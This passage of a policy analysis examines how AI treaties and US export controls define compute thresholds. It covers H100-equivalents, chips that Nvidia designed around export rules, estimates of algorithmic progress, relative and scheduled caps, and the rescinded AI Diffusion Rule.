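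The drafters answer that their agreement is mainly about training, where speed matters more than memory. The text a model learns from is available in advance, so the chips can process thousands of tokens for each pass through the model's parameters, and training speed is usually limited by arithmetic rather than memory. An H20 is therefore a poor chip for training, roughly to the degree its TPP implies.

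The answer is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to its scores. The draft counts this as training, but much of the work is generating the attempts, which is the same job as serving users and depends on memory in the same way. As developers put more of their computation into this stage, a limit on arithmetic speed is a poorer guide to how fast a training run can go. The drafters' answer would not work at all for a treaty that capped inference, as Aguirre proposes.

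Replacing H100-equivalents with the new index would still be a mistake, because a chip's inference capacity depends too much on how its owner uses it. A Nexithon Technologies blog describes results from the industry group MLCommons for Nvidia's Rubin racks. A system produced about 49,000 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, but the same type of system produced only 800 when handling five, although each user got an answer five times as fast. The blog also describes a test in which two companies added shared storage to a server with eight B300s so that it could reuse earlier work, and its output rose 3.7-fold.

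To count chips by benchmark results, a treaty body would have to fix one model, one workload and one level of service, and owners would tune their systems to look slow on that test. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, does not rank chips by a single number: "The cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." Peak arithmetic speed is a cruder measure, but it is a property of the chip and does not change with the software. Drafters would do better to keep TPP for limits on training and add separate limits on memory size and memory speed, which are also on the data sheet.

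### Chips built to fit a rule

Chipmakers have already designed chips around a threshold of this kind. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated like TPP, and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

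Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a maker could avoid it by falling short of one. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left arithmetic performance unchanged. The resulting chip, the A800, first shipped in the same month as the rule, according to You and colleagues. Nvidia then released the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP was 15,824, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal to export. The two chips brought in about 20% of Nvidia's revenue from AI processors until late 2023.

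Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, then built R1 on V3. Scher and colleagues cite R1 as one of the models only slightly above their limit.

In October 2023 the government dropped the test of the links. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to put a chip under the strictest controls, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. The government also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters, to keep makers from selling several smaller chips, each just below 4,800, for buyers to join together. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. A second tier applied to chips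 with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density thresholds restrict chips that pack a lot of speed into a small area, which makes staying below them costly. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon to get below a density of 1.6 and avoid both tiers. That is about three and a half times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

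Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400. Its processor has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9, just below the threshold of 3.2. The new rule didn't measure link speed or memory, and Nvidia increased both. It restored the links to 900 gigabytes per second and gave the chip 96 gigabytes of memory, which is more than the H100 has and faster. You et al. estimate that the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI processor revenue from February 2024 to April 2025. The government then required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed, and a January 2026 rule on sales to China limits both memory speed and TPP.

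The second rule still imposed a real limit, since the H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic performance. The rule did most of what the government wanted for training but failed for inference, which grew in importance while the rule was in force. The lesson for a treaty seems to be that a threshold controls the quantity it measures fairly well, but chipmakers will improve other quantities as far as customers will pay for them.

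A limit on clusters is harder to design around than these export rules because it counts all the chips together. An export threshold thatPermits a chip at 2,399 but restricts one at 2,401 gives chipmakers a strong incentive to design chips just below it. Under the draft agreement, using slightly slower chips only lets an owner have slightly more of them. The draft also covers any cluster that meets either its speed test or its memory test, so staying below one threshold isn't enough to be exempt. However, this also covers some machines that are no use for forbidden training.

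### What the unit needs

Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a party may have sixteen H100s, seven B200s or one Rubin. The number of chips allowed falls as chips improve, so nobody has to amend the agreement or forecast the rate of progress. Because each chip is counted by its own performance, the parties also don't have to choose between indexing to the best chip and indexing to the average one, and a party with older chips may keep more of them.

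The adjustment is automatic only if the parties agree on how much each chip counts, and the simplest way to do that is to attach a table to the treaty. Epoch AI already keeps data on more than 180 accelerators, so much of the work is done. But a legal table would need finer distinctions than a statistical one. Epoch AI's sales data group the B100 with the faster B200, and the H100 with the H200, because Nvidia doesn't report them separately. The resulting error is tolerable in an estimate of world supply, but an owner near a legal limit would dispute it.

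Some chips have no reliable specification. According to You and colleagues, published 16-bit rates for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s across its variants. If only speed counted, the draft would permit an unmonitored cluster of 56 of these chips at the low figure and 39 at the high one. For the newer 910C, they found no published 8-bit rate and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit rate. On Rubin the ratio is more than four, so a similar assumption about a future Chinese chip could understate its 8-bit rate by half. Companies that design chips for their own data centers have even less reason to publish specifications, and under a treaty every party would have an incentive to understate its chips' performance.

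Inspectors would therefore have to test samples. Timing a large matrix multiplication, which consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulates, gives a lower bound on a chip's speed within minutes, but not an upper bound, because the owner could slow the chip's clock or disable a number format for the test and restore it later. To establish an upper bound, inspectors would have to examine the circuit, count its arithmetic units and determine the highest clock speed they can sustain. Makers would resist that, since the design is their most valuable secret. A workable compromise would be to assign an untested chip the highest speed that its processor area and manufacturing process could plausibly support, and let the maker prove a lower one.

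New number formats are the hardest part, because they can change the meaning of the unit after the treaty is signed. Parties could disagree even about a format's bit length. Nvidia's 4-bit format stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up an average of 4.5 bits. Using 4.5 bits instead of 4 would raise the B300's TPP from 54,000 to 60,750. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises a 4-bit rate of 35 quadrillion operations per second for training and 50 quadrillion for inference. The inference rate relies on a feature that compresses data as the chip works. Using that rate would make a Rubin worth 12.6 H100-equivalents instead of 8.8, unless the treaty excluded the feature as it excludes sparse rates.

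Drafters could settle most of this by extending Scher and colleagues' rule for training runs to chips, counting either the TPP or the unweighted number of operations in the chip's fastest format, whichever is higher. That would remove the discount on low-precision operations and make the draft's rules for chips and training runs consistent. It would also rate a Rubin at 17.7 H100-equivalents, so each Rubin would count as a covered cluster on its own and would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

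## What the threshold should hold constant: computation, capability or a gap between states

Counting chips by performance holds the permitted computing power constant, but few governments would sign a treaty just to limit computing power. The right index depends on their aim. A government that fears a particular kind of model wants to keep it out of reach, even as developers need less computation to build it every year, while one that fears a rival may mainly want to stay ahead.

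Let h be the factor by which hardware improves each year, per watt for a power cap or per chip for a chip count. Let a be the factor by which better methods and data cut the computation that a given capability requires. After t years, the physical cap that serves each aim is:

constant computation: original cap ÷ hᵗ

constant capability: original cap ÷ (h × a)ᵗ

constant gap: agreed share × the rival's current capacity

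A threshold in total FLOP holds computation constant without any correction for hardware efficiency gains. To hold capability constant, drafters have to divide it by aᵗ.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

The usual name for a is algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Other researchers have since argued for much lower or much higher figures.

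The case for a lower figure starts with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared how much computation each needed. They concluded that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The second was a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so developers kept getting larger efficiency gains from the same two changes. Statisticians who looked only at dates would have counted these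 gains as a steady flow of new ideas.

If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, a treaty that caps the size of runs would also stop much of the progress. But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large, and left out gains from better data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses these results to dispute the eight-month figure, though its author disclaims any expertise in training language models. It estimates that, apart from the two large changes, core training methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It also argues that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, probably double counted in his guess of about fourfold a year. When engineers adapt their training methods to a new chip's shorter number format, a company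 may record the saving as algorithmic progress even though it comes from the chip. The same double counting could occur in a treaty. If h and a both include the gains from 4-bit arithmetic, the cap tightens twice for one improvement.

In the essay's own test case, a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The author roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware, and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. This split suggests that the FLOP needed to match GPT-2 fell 40-fold, or by a middling factor of about 1.7 a year.

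Estimates are much higher when they track the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, measures capability with scores on a set of AI benchmarks. It finds that the compute needed falls 60-fold each year, based on an average across the levels with weights chosen by judgment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found yearly falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable.

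Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, reviews most of this work and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Ho considers the evidence weak because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used and models soon reach the top of any benchmark, which leaves only a handful of data points for each trend. A rate of 10 would also mean that DeepSeek-V3 used computation a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, from almost six years earlier, although the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of this gain, especially distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation.

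The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The lowest exclude gains from data, which makes sense for studying how algorithms improve but not for a treaty. An inspector has no reason to care whether a developer reached a forbidden capability through a better algorithm or by copying the outputs of an existing model. A treaty needs to account for how little computation somebody would need to reproduce what others have already done. The high estimates come closest to measuring this, though they rest on the poorest data. A rate of 2.8 is therefore probably too low for planning, but reasonable for an example.

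### A threshold that falls threefold a year

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a is 2.8, keeping the same capability out of reach means lowering that limit to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.25 × 10²³ after two. After about four years and five months, the limit would have to be 10²² FLOP, where the draft's oversight begins. From then on, anyone could train a model with the forbidden capability without telling an inspector, and sixteen H100s could do it in about a week.

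The next table repeats the calculation for the other rates. The last column also accounts for hardware efficiency, assuming it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, and shows how much of a 100 MW power cap would remain.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | 10²⁴ ban after two years | Time until the ban falls to 10²² | 100 MW cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core methods only (LessWrong essay) | 1.3 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 18 years | 30 MW |
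| Fixed data and model size (Gundlach) | 1.6 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 years | 20 MW |
| Eight-month halving (Epoch AI, 2024) | 2.8 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 4.4 years | 6.4 MW |
| Best guess, all sources (Ho) | 10 | 10²² | 2 years | 0.5 MW |
| Cheapest model at each level (MIRI) | 60 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 13 months | 14 kW |

The second row comes from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later post that again holds data fixed.

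The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft's ban. If nothing slowed algorithmic progress, a developer who obeyed the ban could match these existing models in about four and a half years at a rate of 2.8-fold a year, or in two years at tenfold a year.

These numbers are the main argument that indexing for hardware alone is inadequate. Suppose a treaty caps a site at 100 MW and never adjusts the cap. After five years, at a rate of 2.8, the site can do what would have taken about 970 times as much computing power at the start. Indexing for hardware removes a factor of 5.4 and leaves a factor of 180. To remove both, the treaty would have to cut the cap to about 100 kW, less than the conventional power allowance for one rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

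*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two ways this defeats a treaty. Developers could train dangerous models in monitored facilities while staying below the limit, which governments can fix by lowering the limit. Developers could also train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and governments would then have to track smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

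Defenders of a hardware-only index can reply that they know what they are measuring. Estimates of h for power run from 1.34 to 1.4, while those of a run from 1.3 to 60. Writing 2.8 into a treaty would cut every party's allowance by almost two thirds each year, based on a number that researchers can't agree on to within a factor of ten. That is a good reason to keep a out of an automatic formula, but it doesn't justify ignoring a altogether. Ignoring it amounts to setting it at exactly 1, which none of the estimates supports.

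Another reply is that a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach's results support this, and researchers who can't run large experiments will presumably find fewer improvements. However, developers could still use stronger existing models as teachers. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities also improved without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if larger runs produced most of the gains.

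Drafters could also start with a safety margin, as Scher and colleagues did by setting their ban at about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training computation. To last five years, the margin would have to be 180-fold at a rate of 2.8-fold a year, or 100,000-fold at a rate of tenfold a year. Even the hundredfold gap between the draft's ban and the largest training runs is smaller than either.

A more promising idea is to use the method behind the high estimates as a trigger. The treaty would name a set of tests and a score, and the ban's threshold would fall whenever somebody reached that score with less computation than before. The parties would not need to forecast anything, but the threshold would fall only after someone had made the advance, and a company that found a method that needed less computation would have a strong reason to hide it. It is probably best to let the cap follow hardware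 automatically and leave algorithmic progress to the judgment of whoever can amend the treaty, with the trigger setting the minimum adjustment.

### Chips measured against a rival's

American export policy has mostly aimed instead to keep China behind. A relative threshold suits that aim because it moves with the rival's progress. It also needs little correction for algorithmic progress as long as new methods spread quickly, since both sides then benefit equally.

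John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary. It would let American companies sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make itself at commercial scale. Intelligence agencies would assess China's best chip every year by its TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory speed. Moolenaar also proposed capping China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, at 10% of the American total, so that China couldn't catch up by buying huge numbers of permitted chips.

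Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware while limiting what they could do with it. His letter therefore rejects a threshold tied to American chips, such as one that lets China buy chips half as fast as the best American chip. Under that rule, China's limit would have risen about ninefold solely because Nvidia's chips improved, from a total processing performance (TPP) of about 7,900 when Nvidia's leading chip was the H100 to 70,000 now that it is Rubin.

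Moolenaar introduced the proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives in April as a bill, the *SCALE Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would publish measures of Chinese AI hardware, reassess them regularly and set an export limit at least once a year. No chip sold to a Chinese buyer, or rented to one remotely, could exceed 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be a Chinese design made in China. Its makers must also produce enough to meet at least 25% of yearly AI hardware demand from China and the bill's other countries of concern, and prototypes don't count. If no chip qualifies, the department must refuse all sales.

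The 384 Huawei 910C chips in a CloudMatrix machine are equivalent to about 300 H100s, which gives each 910C a TPP of roughly 12,400. If the 910C qualified, the limit would be about 13,600, which would rule out the H100 and H200, both at 15,824. But it probably wouldn't qualify. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) estimates that almost 900,000 H200-equivalents is more than twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s from Nvidia. China's entire AI chip output would be less than a quarter of that order, so on these figures the bill would begin as a complete ban.

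The 25% test also creates an abrupt cutoff. At 26% of demand, American companies are allowed to sell chips slightly better than China's best, but at 24% they aren't allowed to sell any. An estimate of Chinese demand can easily be off by more than that difference. Another clause forbids lowering the limit from one period to the next unless the Commerce Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it. The clause is probably meant to give companies some stability, one of the bill's stated aims. The bill doesn't specify which provision takes precedence if a Chinese chip qualifies one year and falls to 24% the next.

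The bill is stricter than the letter on totals. The department would presume against any licence that took the computing power in the countries of concern, or available to their companies, above 5% of the American total. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without any American chips, China would add 4.8% as much computing power as the United States from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips count at their 8-bit rate, and 2% at their 4-bit rate. The 5% limit applies to all hardware in place, not only to one year's additions, but the choice of number format could still decide whether China may buy any American chips. The limit restricts only American exports, so if China's own factories took it past 5%, the bill would do nothing beyond stopping further sales.

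### A fixed line with a relative quota

The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), takes neither approach. It took effect on January 15 and moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B200 exceeds the first with a TPP of 36,000.

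This limit on the performance of each exported chip is fixed, so the chips below it fall further behind with each American generation. The H200 has 44% of the B200's TPP and 11% of Rubin's. A fixed per-chip limit therefore gets stricter relative to the leading chips, whereas a fixed limit on megawatts gets looser.

The relative part of the rule caps the total TPP of each product shipped to China at half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. The cap doesn't depend on China's total computing power. CNAS estimated that it would allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated about a million H200s and potentially another million H100s.

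American buyers have nearly stopped buying both chips, so the quota is now close to a fixed number. But it would grow quickly if officials raised the performance limit. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installs in a year by 250%. If the rule kept its 50% but covered Nvidia's GB300, it would allow 2.5 million of those chips and an increase of more than 1,000%.

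CNAS points out that the administration can change the rule at any time. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, would make that harder by writing the TPP threshold of 21,000 into law. As introduced, the bill also puts chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 in its most restricted category if their TPP is 4,800 or more, so Nvidia couldn't avoid that category by designing a new chip just below 21,000. The government could not change these numbers until two years after sending Congress a national AI strategy.

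Congress may pass a version of that bill soon. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach this version and two other chip bills to the yearly defence bill, and that this version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The SCALE Act is not one of the three. The government still considers H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them.

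### Relative limits in a treaty

A relative limit suits a treaty because it updates itself, so nobody has to predict chip efficiency or agree on a schedule. But a share of a growing total also grows. If American computing capacity rose 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, a 10% share for China would equal all of today's American capacity in two and a half years. China would still be as far behind in proportion, but it could train any model that the United States can train now.

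No treaty partner would accept 10%, so the limit would have to be mutual. For example, a treaty could bar each of two countries from having more than r times the other's computing power. If r is 1.2, neither can lead by more than 20%, but both can grow a hundredfold together. If r is below 1, both can comply only by owning no chips. A mutual ratio can make an arms race less one-sided and may remove some of the motive for it, but it can't stop one. A treaty against dangerous models would also need an absolute ceiling. The ratio could then reassure each party that the other wasn't gaining an advantage below that ceiling.

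Each party would also have to know the other's total. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a critique of the Biden administration's plan for national limits on chip imports, argues that such limits are nearly unworkable at any level. A company can't know whether its next sale would exceed a country's limit unless some agency adds up all firms' sales to that country, including foreign firms' sales. The chip registers in the draft by Scher and colleagues would solve much of this problem, but parties with reliable registers could enforce an absolute limit just as easily.

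The SCALE Act and a mutual ratio would create different incentives to misreport. Under the SCALE Act, a high estimate of Huawei's best chip would let Nvidia sell more and Chinese companies buy more, and only the American government would have an interest in a low estimate. Under a mutual ratio, a country that hid some of its chips would stay within its own limit more easily and lower its rival's allowance, while a country that exaggerated its count would raise its rival's allowance and use up its own. Hiding chips is therefore the better strategy, and a treaty's inspectors would already be looking for hidden chips.

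Drafters can apply the same idea to models instead of countries. A regulator could set the licensing threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its computation. With the largest runs just above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold today would be near 10²⁵, where the European Union has its fixed threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the relative threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵ in a year, while one that held capability constant would fall to 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 14 times lower.

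A threshold that rises with the largest training run suits a regulator who wants to supervise only a few leading companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would have a similar effect. But a rising threshold would release models from regulation because larger ones exist, even if the released models had become no safer. A single company could also raise the threshold for all its competitors with one enormous run. The rule makes little sense as a ban, because once a treaty forbids runs larger than the current record, nobody can set a new record and the limit stays fixed.

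### Slowing the gains instead

A treaty could also try to keep h and a close to 1, so its thresholds would hardly need to change. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would do this by restricting research. The restrictions cover methods that make leading models more capable or cheaper to develop and run, training spread over many sites or on consumer hardware, and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. They also cover advances in AI chip manufacturing and designs for faster or more efficient chips. A division of the treaty's agency would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

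Barnett argues that lowering a threshold works only while the clusters it covers are large enough to find, and that governments can't withdraw a cheaper method once it is public. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. "A few months" seems too pessimistic unless the highest estimates are right. At a rate of 2.8, the draft's ban threshold would take more than four years to fall to the unmonitored level, and at a rate of 60, about one year.

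The restrictions would have large drawbacks. More efficient methods and chips also make ordinary AI services cheaper and reduce the electricity they need, so blocking the dangerous efficiency gains would block these benefits too. Without a clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, the restrictions could easily spread to processors for other purposes. A ban on teaching and publishing would also raise free speech questions that American courts have not settled even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication was constitutional.

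Enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the leading methods, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret program. But researchers can move to a country that won't cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers is unlikely to let them examine its classified research. Interviews also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

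Article VIII's restrictions on chip research would be much easier to enforce than its restrictions on algorithms. A faster chip matters only if it is mass-produced, which very few factories can do, while a better training method may fit in a short document. Unfortunately, the chip restrictions are also less needed, because a treaty can count each chip by its performance. They would mainly help inspectors, by keeping a forbidden cluster from fitting into an ever smaller building.

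## Changing the threshold on a fixed schedule

If chips keep improving and the cap stays in megawatts, somebody has to keep lowering the number. The parties could do this in advance by writing a list of dates and lower caps into the treaty they sign. Such a scheduled ratchet needs a forecast of how fast efficiency will grow:

power cap in year t = original cap ÷ (1 + assumed growth)ᵗ

An index can instead use measured efficiency, which somebody has to collect every year:

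power cap in year t = original cap × starting efficiency ÷ efficiency measured in year t − 1

The measurement of efficiency is always a little out of date. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a cap based on last year's figure permits up to 40% more computation than intended. The excess is still at most 40% five years later, because each new measurement corrects the previous one, whereas errors in a fixed schedule accumulate.

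### When the forecast is wrong

Under a schedule, permitted computation changes by the ratio of actual to assumed growth:

permitted computation = original computation × ((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))ᵗ

The table applies this to a 100 MW cap whose drafters assumed growth of 1.4 times a year. The last three columns give permitted computation as a share of the original.

| Year | Scheduled cap | Efficiency grows 1.3 times a year | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
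|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 MW | 93% | 100% | 114% |
| 2 | 51 MW | 86% | 100% | 131% |
| 3 | 36 MW | 80% | 100% | 149% |
| 5 | 19 MW | 69% | 100% | 195% |
| 10 | 3.5 MW | 48% | 100% | 380% |

Both errors are realistic, even though published estimates of efficiency growth range only from 1.34 to 1.4 times a year. Between the H100 and Rubin, the computation available from 100 MW grew about 1.3 times a year at 16 bits and about 1.6 times at 8 bits. A cap set when the H100 came out, assuming growth of 1.4, would now be too tight for 16-bit computation and too loose for 8-bit. At 4 bits, growth was about 1.9 times a year, and five years at that rate would make the same cap more than four times too loose.

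If the parties consider too much computing power the worse error, they should assume faster growth than they expect. If they assume that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and it actually grows by 1.6, computing power would be 38% too high after five years, instead of 95%. But if efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the parties would lose half their computing power over those five years, and they would probably demand a new schedule long before then.

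### Annual cuts or one cut per generation

The formula describes smooth growth, but chips improve in jumps, when a new generation is released. Nvidia's last two generations arrived about two years apart. If each generation doubles efficiency, a treaty could halve the cap every two years, on the expected release date, or cut it by 29% every year, which gives about the same reduction over two years.

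If the new chip arrives on time, halving the cap leaves a party that upgrades immediately with exactly the intended computation, while annual cuts leave it 29% short for the year before the release. If the chip arrives a year early, the halving schedule permits twice the intended computation until the cut, and the annual schedule permits 1.4 times. If it arrives a year late, both schedules leave the party with half the intended computation when the second year's cut takes effect. Annual cuts therefore permit less computation than intended before an on-time release, but they also limit the excess when chips come early, which seems a good tradeoff for a treaty against dangerous training runs.

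The parties could also tie each cut to an event, such as the first sale of a chip twice as efficient as the last reference chip. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this kind of trigger in Plan A, its proposal for an international AI agreement. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, governments might need new limits on consumer hardware if production seemed on track to reach about twice current levels. Tying cuts to events would let them come sooner if efficiency rose faster than expected, but a chipmaker could delay a cut by selling a chip that was only 1.9 times as efficient.

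### The AI Diffusion Rule

No government has yet operated a cap on AI computing that changed on a schedule. The closest case is the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the Biden administration published in its last week. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips in those countries almost freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, got quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP).

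Each country in this middle group could install 790 million TPP of licensed chips, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, under a single quota covering 2025 through 2027. The bureau could double the quota for a government that gave security assurances. A buyer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The dated steps applied to companies that met strict security standards and became "National Validated End Users". Each could install a rising amount of computing power in each country, separate from the country's quota:

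| Period | Company ceiling, millions of TPP | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Like the falling power cap a treaty would set, these rising ceilings depended on a forecast. The bureau estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and how fast that size would grow over three years. It then set the ceilings about 12 months behind that forecast. It published the ceilings for all three years at once to give industry predictability, but set none after 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would review later allocations every year.

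The ceilings were meant to trail the leading developers' needs by a year, so each one implies an estimate of what those developers needed a year earlier. The bureau apparently expected them to need about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. But xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, and a validated company could not have matched it until the third quarter of 2026, about 16 months later. This evidence, available within two months of publication, suggests that the real gap would have been longer than the intended year. It doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the largest cluster in existence may be bigger than a leading model requires.

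The bureau could have avoided the forecast by setting each ceiling at the size of the largest known cluster 12 months earlier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar delay for models, under which companies could use an AI model in their AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months before. A fixed delay updates the limit automatically, but applying one to clusters would require companies to disclose how large their clusters are.

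The country quota had a different weakness, which was that a fixed amount of TPP covers fewer chips as chips become more powerful. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculated that 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP would cover only 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The 2027 estimate was close, since the quota comes to about 5,600 Rubins. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the top company ceiling as up to 320,000 advanced chips, which by the same arithmetic is about 36,000 Rubins.

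CSIS presents this as a cap that becomes more restrictive, but the quota shrinks only relative to the leading clusters. The permitted computing power doesn't fall, because each new chip does more. At the start of 2025, a country's quota was larger than the ceiling for one validated company. By 2027, it would have been less than a sixth of that ceiling.

### The objections and the withdrawal

The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and said it would impose country quotas on a vast range of mainstream computing products. CSIS warned that countries in the middle group would resent being kept a generation behind and might look for alternatives to American technology. It expected Malaysia, which was building data centers very quickly, to suffer most. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, Lennart Heim of the research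 organisation RAND pointed out that chips improve exponentially while the definition of a controlled chip stays fixed. More and more products would meet the definition, perhaps eventually including Apple's desktop processors, so officials would have to keep reassessing it.

Most of these complaints concern who received a quota and how large it was. The dated steps attracted less criticism, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wanted more of them. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, they wrote that the licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s was too generous, partly because a buyer could set up several shell companies. They proposed starting at around 300 H100-equivalents and doubling the number each year for three years "to account for chip performance improvements".

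The proposal does raise the allowance on a fixed schedule, but the stated reason doesn't fit the unit, because H100-equivalents already account for performance. Three doublings would raise the allowance from 300 to 2,400, which is eight times as much computing power and more than the original 1,700. The reason makes sense if the aim is to let small buyers keep getting about 300 physical chips as each chip improves, but doubling every year is too fast even for that. If speed per chip grows 1.6 times a year, it roughly quadruples in three years, so the allowance would cover nearly 600 chips.

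The rule never took effect in practice because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it just before exporters' May 15, 2025 compliance deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* describes months of uncertainty afterwards.

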